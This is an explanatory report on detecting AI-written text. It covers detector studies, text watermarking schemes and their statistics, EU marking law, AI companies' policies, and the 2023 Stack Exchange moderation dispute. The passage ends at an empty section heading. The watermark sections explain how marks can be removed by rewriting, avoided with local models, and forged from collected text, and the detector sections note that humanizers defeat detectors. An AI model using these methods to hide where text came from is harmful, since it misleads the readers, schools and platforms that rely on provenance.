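Researchers haven't agreed on a definition either. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare definitions from earlier papers. One covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include an essay in which a machine corrected only the commas. Another requires the text to be cohesive, grammatical and relevant, so a chatbot's rambling answer wouldn't count. They argue that in practice detectors target the text LLMs produce from the most common and direct prompts, which is only part of what LLMs can write.

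Geng and Poibeau also argue that people's own writing is changing, possibly because people learn from the LLM text they read. They cite studies that found traces of LLM vocabulary even in speech. They therefore expect the gap between human and LLM text to narrow, though not to close. The mathematical argument for convergence described the opposite change, with models becoming more like people.

Geng and Poibeau conclude that accurate detection is impossible in many practical cases. The lack of a definition doesn't fully support that conclusion, because some texts are still clearly human-written or clearly AI-written, and the best detectors of 2026 separate those well. But for text in between, the same score can be right under one definition and wrong under another. Geng and Poibeau accept that detectors are useful under specific conditions, if people treat the scores as a reference and don't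 use them to decide a case.

### The Notre Dame experiment

Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame wanted to know whether detectors treat a student who polishes original work with an LLM differently from one who has it write the whole draft. They used 642 English abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology as a stand-in for student work. Of these, 306 dated from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25.

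Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract: one refined from the original alone, one refined from the original with the full article for context, and one written from the article alone. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored every version at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers then ran every version through the humanizer Undetectable AI and scored it again. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

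| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article as context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, humanized | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

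Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, so by the rule of three, the false positive rate on them could be as high as about 1%. The flags on recent originals may not be errors, because nobody knows which authors used an LLM. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent abstracts in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. The usual style of each field can't fully explain these differences, since Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from a decade earlier in those fields. Some authors may have used an LLM, and others may have started to write more like one, as Geng and Poibeau would predict, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

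Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. The detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the abstracts that an LLM had refined without seeing the article, but missed at least 96% of the humanized AI versions. A school can ban AI editing, which would deny legitimate help to multilingual and inexperienced writers, or allow some and enforce its rules with tools that flag permitted help and miss cheating. The researchers recommend never treating a detector score as sufficient evidence of misconduct, and checking any flag against the student's drafting history.

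The school's rule determines whether those flags on refined abstracts are mistakes. If it bans all generative AI, the flags are correct, and the errors are the refined abstracts that passed. If it allows polishing, the flags are false accusations. Karr and colleagues make this point too, and warn that treating the flags on refined text and the misses on humanized text as two error rates from the same test would be a "category error". Pangram was good at the narrower task of telling refined abstracts from originals, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the older set and 0.91 on the recent one.

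Under the "refine" prompt, Gemini had to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and change at least something, which goes beyond a grammar check. A student who only wanted the spelling fixed might get a much lower score. The study didn't use student essays or look at actual punishments.

Whether an abstract gets flagged also depends more on whether the writer used a humanizer than on whether the writer was honest. Humanizing cut the flag rate on refined abstracts to below 4% too. Without it, Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts written from the article, so a cheat who doesn't use a humanizer is still more likely to be flagged than an honest editor. A humanizer that works helps anyone who uses it, but honest writers have little reason to look for one.

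### Measuring the amount of editing

When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent refined abstracts it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. Thai and colleagues instead built EditLens, a detector that estimates how much an LLM has changed a human text.

To train it, they had LLMs edit human texts using a collection of 303 prompts, and then measured how far each result had moved from its source. One of their two measures converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and calculates:

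amount of editing = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

Identical texts score 0. EditLens learned to predict this number from the edited version alone, since a teacher or moderator won't have the original.

EditLens correctly sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated 90.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the version of Pangram then available. It did somewhat worse on emails, which weren't in its training data, and on text from an unfamiliar model.

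The researchers also applied nine of the standard edits in Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, to human texts. "Fix any mistakes" got the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" got the highest. The scores reasonably rank the edits by how much they change a text, but they don't show how much the writer contributed. For example, a good summary counts as one of the heaviest edits even though it contains only the writer's own points.

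AI editing changes the style of a text differently from the way AI generation does. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared human, AI-generated and AI-edited texts on 14 features of style in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. In generated text, the vocabulary was more varied than in human text and word use was more even. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and made word use less even. A detector trained only on fully human and fully AI text may therefore rely on the wrong signs in edited text.

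The reverse case, where a person edits AI text, is no easier to classify. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment with 81 participants in which editing moved LLM text towards the writer's own style but left it closer to the model's style than to the writer's unaided work. Whether the edited text counts as human-written therefore depends on whether a rule considers the shift towards the writer's style or which style the final text is closer to.

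Pangram Labs has built the EditLens approach into its commercial detector and divided the scale into four bands. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) defines a score up to 0.25 as human, up to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, up to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher as AI. A school could adopt these bands, but one company chose them, and they may not match what the school's rules allow.

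Stricter rules also produce more false accusations. Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection* reports that its detector labelled about one human essay in 15,000 as fully AI-generated, but one in 700 as lightly AI-assisted. A rule against any AI help would wrongly flag about 0.16% of human essays, 25 times as many as a rule against full generation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that counting "mixed" labels as AI use raised the false positive rates of both Pangram and GPTZero.

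### Locating the AI-written part

Sometimes a text does divide cleanly, for example when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, look for the points where the author changes. They give each sentence a detector score. For each possible break, with n₁ sentences before it and n₂ after it, they calculate:

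strength of break = √(n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × |average score before − average score after|

The square root gives less weight to a break with only one or two sentences on one side, where the average is unreliable. If the strongest break passes a threshold, the program splits the text there and searches each part again. An improved version gives more weight to longer sentences, whose scores are more reliable. The method assumes each segment has only one author, so it isn't designed for a draft that a model has polished throughout.

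Even when each sentence has a clear author, the passages by each author may be too short to detect. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reports a 2024 test on 1,445 texts that people and a model wrote together. The best method scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the true labels and 1 is perfect agreement. In almost half of the texts, the average passage by a single author was three sentences or fewer.

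Newer tools may do better. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, say that Pangram 4 has improved at finding boundaries and at detecting AI help scattered through a text. But *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* reports that the later Pangram 4.1 rated a published article 93% human, even though the article openly credits many passages to ChatGPT. Some of those passages were in segments that Pangram had labelled human with high confidence. One article can't give an error rate, but in this case the true authorship was public.

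For edits spread through a whole text, *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and reports two numbers, the scope of the editing and its intensity. Their product gives the overall amount:

overall editing = scope × intensity

A single percentage can hide differences in how a model was used. Suppose the overall score is scope (how much of the text the model affected) multiplied by intensity (how heavily it affected that part). An essay with one ghostwritten paragraph might have a scope of 0.2 and an intensity of 0.9, while an essay lightly polished throughout might have a scope of 0.9 and an intensity of 0.2. Both would score 0.18, though many teachers would treat them very differently.

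### Separating ideas from words

None of these methods tests Gigot's claim that the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, to estimate whether a person or a model supplied a document's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. They had LLMs reduce a million web documents to outlines and reword the training outlines to remove the original phrasing. They then trained IdeaLens to predict from an outline whether Pangram had labelled the full document human or AI. This assumes that the words and ideas in each training document came from the same source, which won't always be true.

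In one experiment, LLMs wrote documents from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents when the prompt gave only a topic, and 6.8% when it gave a full outline. Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the documents written from full outlines. In Karr and colleagues' data, IdeaLens flagged 8.2% of the abstracts that an LLM had produced from human-written ones, while Pangram 4 flagged 96.4%.

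In the opposite case, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories in their own words from the outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them and Pangram flagged 8%. The writers had generally added new events or details about the setting to the stories that IdeaLens missed, so some of the misses may reflect human ideas.

General-purpose LLMs can make the same distinction. Desai and colleagues asked them to judge ideas and prose separately. In the full collection, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified whether the ideas came from a human or an AI 89% to 90% of the time, compared with 87% for IdeaLens. These figures give equal weight to the four combinations of human or AI ideas and prose.

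Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 97%, but it was tested only on the smaller sample. It recognised the AI ideas in 98% of the human-written stories, while Gemini 4 Argon recognised them in only 30%. The evidence that AI ideas can be detected in human prose is thin, because both studies use the same 50 stories and share several authors.

IdeaLens rates ideas as more AI-like when their details could apply to almost anything or their claims go beyond the evidence. It rates them as more human when the writer cites sources a reader could look up or admits drawbacks. It flagged only 0.01% of 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT, even though plenty of people write vaguely and overstate their case. Its developers acknowledge that it is weaker on short texts and doesn't cleanly handle a mix of ideas from a person and a model.

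IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as AI-generated, with a probability of 98.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues say this isn't direct evidence of how he wrote it. Even if the verdict is right, Druckenmiller may sincerely hold an opinion that a chatbot suggested. Gigot also defended the op-ed as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

### Which distinction a platform needs

The tools' definitions conflict most over light edits. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides texts that change from human to AI in steps, and the lightest AI version typically changes about 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues count that version as AI prose because an LLM has edited it. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so it may label the same text human. IdeaLens should also label it human,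 because the ideas haven't changed. Each label can be correct by its own definition, so a platform needs to choose what it wants to know before it compares the tools' accuracy.

Judges of a language exam or prose competition need to know who chose the words, because they assess the wording. Journal editors may care more about who had the ideas, and could accept a research paper that a model translated or polished. Detectors of AI-generated ideas are better suited to that question than ordinary detectors, but they are too new and too narrowly tested to support an accusation.

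Readers of a hotel review need to know whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel, and the review site needs someone it can hold responsible if the review is false. Whether a model helped write the review matters much less. A detector of AI prose would probably flag an honest review that a guest translated with an LLM, but miss a fake one that someone wrote by hand without ever staying there.

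## Could AI companies mark the text their models produce?

AI companies can mark the text their models produce, and since August 2026 EU law has required them to. Google marks text from Gemini, Anthropic marks text from Claude, and OpenAI has begun to mark some of ChatGPT's. The usual method, a watermark hidden in the choice of words, works well on long, unedited prose. But it would be of little use to a social platform today, because most posts are short, people can edit the mark away or use a model without one, and the AI companies control who may run their detectors.

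### How a watermark works

Kirchenbauer (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the scheme that most later ones build on. It adds a few steps each time the model chooses a token:

1. The program feeds the previous token and a secret key into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. It uses that output to split the vocabulary into a favoured "green" part and the rest.
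3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token, then turns the scores into probabilities as usual.
4. It picks a token, and starts again with a new green list for the next one.

The bonus matters only where more than one word is plausible. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words and only one is green, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. A green word that had a 0.1% chance still has less than a 1% chance with the bonus, so the model rarely writes something absurd just because it is green.

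The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, g of them are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is:

z = (g − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time, and a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones. Someone writing without the key would hit about 100, give or take 7, so z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 75,000 times. The result depends heavily on length, even when the green share stays at 65%:

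| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of as many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | about 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | about 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |

### A false positive rate from arithmetic

The figures in the last column can be calculated without collecting human writing. A person without the key can't know which tokens are green, so each token they write has about an even chance of being green, whatever their style. For a 200-token text, the detector's owner can set the threshold at 117 green tokens for a false positive rate of 1%, or at 127 for 0.01%. A classifier's error rate can only be estimated from sample texts, and Fairoze, Garg and Jha point out that detectors such as GPTZero offer no guarantee. The finding that detectors flag non-native English writers more often doesn't carry over directly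 to watermarks, because a watermark test depends on the key rather than on how predictable the prose is.

However, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that the guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over all the keys a company might have drawn, while a real company draws one key and uses it on everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a company that draws the tenth key will make ten times as many false accusations as it advertises.

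Researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several schemes on large collections of unmarked text, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. For Kirchenbauer's scheme, the average rate across keys was within the target, but on the worst collection about 15% of keys had a rate above 1.5%. This happens because some word pairs are very common. If a key makes many of the usual words after "the" green, the detector will find too many green tokens in almost everybody's writing.

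A stricter threshold fixes this. To keep the total risk of a false flag to 1%, Dao and colleagues set the average false-flag rate over all keys to 0.0025%, which is 0.5% of 0.5%. At most one key in 200 can then have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. The risk of drawing such a key, plus the risk of a false flag from any other key, is at most 1%. With this threshold, none of the 1,000 keys had a false-flag rate above 1.5% on any collection, and Kirchenbauer's scheme still caught 99.3% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens, down from 99.8%. The drop is larger on short passages.

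### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. This method also changes only how the program picks each token, so the model needs no retraining. Instead of adding a bonus, the program runs a tournament between several candidate tokens drawn according to the model's own probabilities. It scores each one using the key and the preceding tokens, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances until one is left, which goes into the text. To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores and tests whether they are higher than expected by chance.

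In the configuration that companies report using, the tournament doesn't change how likely each word is, averaged over keys. If "overcast" and "grey" were equally likely to end a sentence about the weather, the model still uses each about half the time, but the key determines which one appears where.

Google has used its SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. The company compared user ratings of marked and unmarked text across nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public version on two open-weight models and found that the watermark changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the same prompt did. On programming problems, the watermark did not affect one model but lowered the other's success rate from 63.8% to 60.7%.

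Their detector was less impressive, catching 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, with a false positive rate of 1%. On code its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because there were so few plausible next tokens that the key never changed the output. They used the simplest detector for SynthID-Text, which averages the scores. The trained detector that Google also published may catch more.

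But that trained detector loses the main advantage of a watermark. There is no known formula for how it scores unmarked text, so its owner has to set the threshold from samples, as with a classifier. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary web text, the detector met its 1% false-positive target on similar text. On Python code, the false-positive rate exceeded 1.5% for all 1,000 keys and averaged more than a third. The researchers suspect that Google uses this kind of detector but can't confirm it. The stricter threshold did fix the simpler averaging detector, which has an approximate formula for its scores on unmarked text.

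### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, gave the older systems the extra time (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The fine for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

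The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. About 190 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. She puts the threshold, which was discussed with major AI providers, at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Most comments and replies on a social platform are shorter than that.

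It is still unsettled how well a text watermark has to work. Robust methods for marking text barely exist yet, and the Commission's final guidelines don't resolve that problem, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies can't omit the marking because of cost alone, and national authorities will decide how strict to be.

Article 50 also requires anyone who publishes AI text on a matter of public interest to label it visibly, unless the text is under editorial control. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes this rule. Readers will notice the label more than the hidden mark. The marking duties in California's AI Transparency Act cover only images, video and audio, not text.

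### What AI companies do, and why they hesitated

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. The company said people could easily defeat the watermark, for example by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. It also worried that the watermark would count against non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to polish their English. It expected even a low false positive rate to produce many wrong flags at scale, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reported.

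Companies also had a commercial reason not to mark their text. In an OpenAI survey from April 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison (2024) argued that a company which marked its text would therefore lose customers without stopping determined cheaters, who could switch to a competitor. A legal duty on every provider to mark text reduces that worry, at least in Europe.

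In October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain. It is adding the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and developers elsewhere can switch it on for some models. OpenAI hasn't made it a global default, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

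Anthropic went further and marks Claude's text worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, and its December list of supported models includes many released before August. Some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. A tool that supposedly removed the mark gained more than 10,000 stars within a week on GitHub, a code-sharing site, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

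Some users feared that the watermark would identify them. Anthropic says it contains no information about the user, and the published method doesn't include any. But as Nemecek and colleagues explain, a company could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Outsiders cannot check how a company assigns its keys.

### Who can use the detectors

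A social platform can't simply run these tests on its posts. OpenAI limits access to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of false positives and false negatives. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and EU civil society groups as eligible, along with some business customers checking their own output. Each company also has its own keys and there is no shared detector, so a platform would have to ask every company about every post.

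Checking each post with every company's detector would also produce more false positives. If ten companies each offered a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, about 9.6% of human-written posts would trigger at least one of them. At 0.01% each, about 0.1% would. So a platform should insist on very strict thresholds, though these mostly rule out checking short posts.

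Even a correct detection does not establish who did the work. If someone writes an article in French and asks Claude for an English version, the result carries a full watermark, since Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A watermark can therefore help enforce a rule about who chose the words, but it is poor evidence of whose ideas they express.

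### Removing, avoiding and forging the mark

Rewriting weakens a watermark out of proportion to the number of words changed. In Kirchenbauer's scheme, a token's colour depends on that token and the one before it, so changing one token can also change the colour of the next. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, only about 56% of pairs of adjacent tokens survive (0.75²). In the example with 130 green tokens, the count would drop to about 117, which unmarked text reaches about 1% of the time.

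SynthID-Text and textGrain both use the four preceding tokens, so random changes to a quarter of the tokens would leave only 24% of the positions intact (0.75⁵). That helps explain why textGrain's detection rate fell to 17% in OpenAI's test once a quarter of the words had changed. Using more preceding tokens makes bad keys rarer on most text, but it also leaves fewer positions intact after editing.

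*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any watermark design can resist rewriting. If an attacker can judge whether a text is still good and can keep producing altered versions of it, they can remove any watermark that preserves quality, even without knowing the key. Roughly, after enough changes the text is just one of the many good answers to the same prompt, and a detector that flagged most good answers would flag human ones too.

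The theorem rules out a permanent watermark, but it doesn't show that removing one is easy or that light editing is enough. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can't tell a good version from a bad one, such as a student with a technical essay they don't understand. In practice, that student can probably use another model to compare the versions.

It is usually simpler to avoid the mark altogether. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer controls how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out. Some schemes address this by building the mark into the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. GaussMark, one of the schemes Dao and colleagues tested, makes a small random change to the weights. A new model could carry such a mark, but the unmarked models people have already downloaded will keep working.

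Forged watermarks could get honest writers falsely accused. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations* notes that researchers have managed to fake such marks. In a scheme where the green list depends on one previous word, someone who collects enough marked text can estimate which word pairs the key makes more likely, then write a passage full of them and attribute it to someone else. Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but the accused person must then rely on the company's verdict. Kirchenbauer suggested that social platforms could run a public detector, which would let outsiders check the result but would also help forgers if it exposed the key. Fairoze and colleagues propose a watermark that only the holder of a private key can create but anyone can verify with a public key. People could still use a public test to confirm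 that they had edited the mark away.

### Stored outputs and signed records

An AI company could also keep a searchable record of everything its models write. This would work even on predictable text such as computer code, which offers too few choices of wording to hold a watermark. The simplest record is a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the exact text, but changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint. To find edited copies, the company would have to keep the text itself or a numerical summary of its meaning. With any of these records, short messages written by people could be mistaken for AI output, because a common phrase such as "Thanks, that fixed it" is almost certain to appear among billions of stored outputs.

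A searchable archive poses a much greater privacy risk than a watermark, which requires no stored conversations. People ask chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their employers. The archive would have to keep some trace of the answers even after users deleted them, and a leak or a court order could expose it. An employer could also search for a resignation letter and learn whether the employee had used a chatbot to write it. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Take Shape as Second Draft Code Released* describes fingerprinting as optional in the draft code of March 2026.

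Signed records do not require an archive. When Claude creates an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a cryptographically signed note saying that Claude made or processed it. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo editors also use, and any compatible program can read it. Forging the signature would require the signer's private key, so a valid note is stronger evidence of where a file came from than a statistical test. But the note is stored alongside the content, so taking a screenshot or changing the format can remove it. Copying words from a chatbot into a comment box also leaves the note behind, so a platform could use signed records for uploaded images but would rarely see one on a written post.

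## What can a platform learn from how an account behaves?

A platform can't check most posts for a watermark, but its servers record when an account posted, which device it used and sometimes whether the text came in one block. These behavioural signals can expose accounts that post in bulk or work together, but they are much weaker evidence that an ordinary user pasted in a single chatbot answer. Both points mattered in a 2023 dispute between Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites, and its volunteer moderators.

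### Why Stack Exchange turned against detectors

Moderators of Stack Overflow, a programming site and the network's largest, banned AI-generated answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. Users had posted thousands of answers that looked right but were often wrong, and spotting the errors took expertise. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the volunteers who check quality could not keep up, so moderators had to deal with users rather than individual posts. The company let moderators suspend users for up to 30 days for a first offence.

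On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI use in general and to stop treating detector results as evidence. In the message, which it published two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023), the company said it had run detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, and that they misclassified 32% (±6 percentage points) as AI-written. If a moderator acted when either of two detectors flagged a post, the error rate rose to about 50%. When both had to flag it, the rate was still about 12%.

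The company took the 50% figure to mean that half of the flagged posts could be human-written. But when AI text is rare, a 50% false positive rate means that far more than half of the flags are wrong. If 2.5% of answers were AI-written, about 95% of the flags would be wrong even if the detectors caught every AI answer.

Stack Exchange also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict. The ratio was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. The company blamed detectors that mistake non-native English for AI text. But as one user replied, people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. The suspension figures are consistent with both explanations.

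Under the new instructions, moderators could act only on an author's freely given admission. This included obvious leftovers from a chatbot, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff. An unusually fast series of answers justified a review of their quality but not a suspension.

A week later, Philippe, the company's head of community management, published more of the data in *GPT on the platform*. His team had tested a detector hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 500 answers from before ChatGPT, each at least 400 characters long. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged one in 5.5. The rate fell to one in 13 at 0.90 and one in 20 at 0.97. Philippe said the company wouldn't even discuss using a detector unless it produced fewer than one false positive in 50. The tool reached that level only at a threshold of 0.9975, where the sample was too small for a precise estimate.

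It isn't clear what the one-in-50 limit is a share of. Philippe said it would have meant about 150 wrong suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months, which is one in 50 of 7,500 cases. But his other figures imply that the site received roughly 28,000 answers a week in early 2023, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in 50 human answers would have made about 550 mistakes a week. The limit therefore makes sense as the share of suspensions that are wrong, or as an error rate among answers somebody already suspects, but it would be far too loose for screening every post.

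### Estimating AI use from drafts

The company had rejected detectors, so it needed another way to measure AI use. Its sites automatically save a draft several seconds after a writer stops typing. Someone who composes an answer in the box usually leaves more drafts than someone who pastes in a finished one.

Many honest users also leave few drafts, because they write in another program or don't pause until they have finished. Stack Exchange therefore looked at the balance between answers with many drafts and answers with few, and at how it changed over time. A simplified version of the method, with invented numbers, shows what this can reveal. Let q be the share of answers that had few drafts before ChatGPT, and s the share now. If every AI answer is pasted and human habits haven't changed, then:

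share of answers that are AI-written = (s − q) / (1 − q)

If q is 20% and s is 22%, the estimate is 2.5%. In a week with 10,000 answers, 2,200 would have few drafts, and 250 of those would be AI-written. The estimate of the total would be correct, but a moderator who deleted every answer with few drafts would be wrong 89% of the time. Philippe acknowledged this limit and said the measure couldn't show whether a particular post or person had used AI. Random variation can also push the result below zero. If s were 19.5% one week, the formula would give −0.6%. Philippe also attributed the negative values in the company's own estimates to random variation.

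By Stack Overflow's own measure, the site received about 700 AI-written answers a week between January and March 2023, or 2.5% of all answers. By June, this had fallen to between 70 and 100 a week.

Philippe then compared this figure with the number of suspensions. Before moderators could suspend people for AI use, about 0.4% of users who posted at least three answers in a week were suspended within three weeks. Afterwards, 6.6% were. If all those users had posted exactly three AI answers, there would have been at least 330 AI answers a week, more than three times the estimate. He concluded that moderators were probably suspending many innocent people, although he couldn't rule out that false positives were rare.

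This comparison has a weakness even if the draft estimate is right. A user might write three answers without AI one week, start using ChatGPT the next, and be suspended the week after. Philippe's method would count those first three answers as AI-written, which could explain some of the gap between 330 and 100.

### What moderators said was wrong with the measure

Moderators objected that the company had treated its draft count as more accurate than their own judgment without testing either. In replies on Stack Exchange, they said they knew detectors were unreliable and didn't depend on them, but looked at writing style, posting frequency and the user's history. They had offered to take a blind test on posts of known origin, but the company declined. One commenter had just found a user who posted 14 obvious ChatGPT answers in an hour, about as many as the company thought the entire site received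 in a day.

The measure also assumed that people who posted AI answers would keep behaving the same way. Stack Overflow sometimes shows a captcha, a test meant to block bots, to anyone who pastes an answer too soon after opening a page. This gives people a reason to slow down. Others might change a few words to make the answer sound less like a chatbot, which would leave extra drafts.

In the invented example, suppose that AI users still write 2.5% of answers, but half of their answers now leave a normal number of drafts. The share of all answers with few drafts falls from 22% to 20.75%, and the formula puts AI use at only 0.9%. Measured AI use would drop by more than 60% with no change in actual use. Draft counts alone therefore can't show whether the decline that Philippe reported was real or whether AI users had changed their habits.

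A browser extension from February 2023 was weaker evidence that people had adapted than one reply claimed. The reply cited it as proof because it seemed to type out ChatGPT's answers at human speed. But Omielan (2023) noted in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* that the extension apparently didn't type into Stack Overflow's answer box, so its effect on drafts was unclear.

Philippe's other evidence came from appeals. He said the company could not substantiate many of the AI suspensions that users had appealed, though it could nearly always verify what moderators had done in other kinds of case. Stack Overflow's moderators replied that company staff had contacted them about only three such appeals. One user had admitted using ChatGPT, and staff had accepted the evidence against another. In the third case, nobody had confirmed AI use, but a staff member agreed that the user probably hadn't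 written each answer for the question it was posted under. The moderators asked to see the other appeals so they could correct any mistakes or keep better records.

The company also feared that wrongful suspensions were driving away the people who answered most questions. The number of users posting at least three answers a week had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. But one long reply showed that new questions were falling too, while the number of answers per question had stayed close to its earlier trend. People who took their questions to ChatGPT left fewer for others to answer. This is a simpler explanation for much of the decline, though it doesn't show that the suspensions were fair.

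### The strike and the settlement

Moderators and other volunteers went on strike on 5 June 2023. They objected to the new rule and to how the company had imposed it, since its private instructions to moderators were stricter than the version it published. Spam built up on the larger sites, partly because volunteers had switched off SmokeDetector, the program they use to catch it.

The AI rule was only one cause of the strike. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,070 messages about the strike and interviews with 14 users, moderators and former employees. Many traced the conflict to 2019, when the company removed a popular moderator without warning. One former moderator thought the same AI problem wouldn't have led to a strike in 2015, because people still trusted the company then.

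Stack Exchange and its moderators reached an agreement on 2 August, and the call to strike ended five days later. The company then adopted an interim policy that let moderators act on one strong sign of AI use or on several weak ones. A strong sign was one that almost never occurs in human posts. Moderators didn't have to file their reasons each time, but had to be able to give them if staff asked. The company also agreed to contact moderators about unclear appeals and to help test how well moderators could recognise AI posts.

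The list of signs remained secret at the moderators' request. Philippe was willing to release examples if the moderators wanted, but advised against it because the list could become a "road map" for evasion. Secrecy also means that a suspended user can't challenge the evidence, because they don't know what it is. The agreement reduced that problem by letting staff check a moderator's reasons, though it didn't give the user the same access.

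Stack Overflow still bans all AI-generated content, including answers that a person wrote and a model reworded. Under the July 2026 version of the rule, moderators can penalise someone for AI use even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable. Other sites on the Stack Exchange network set their own rules. MathOverflow, which is for research mathematics, asks people to disclose AI use and may warn or suspend those who repeatedly post AI-generated mathematics.

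### What one account's history can show

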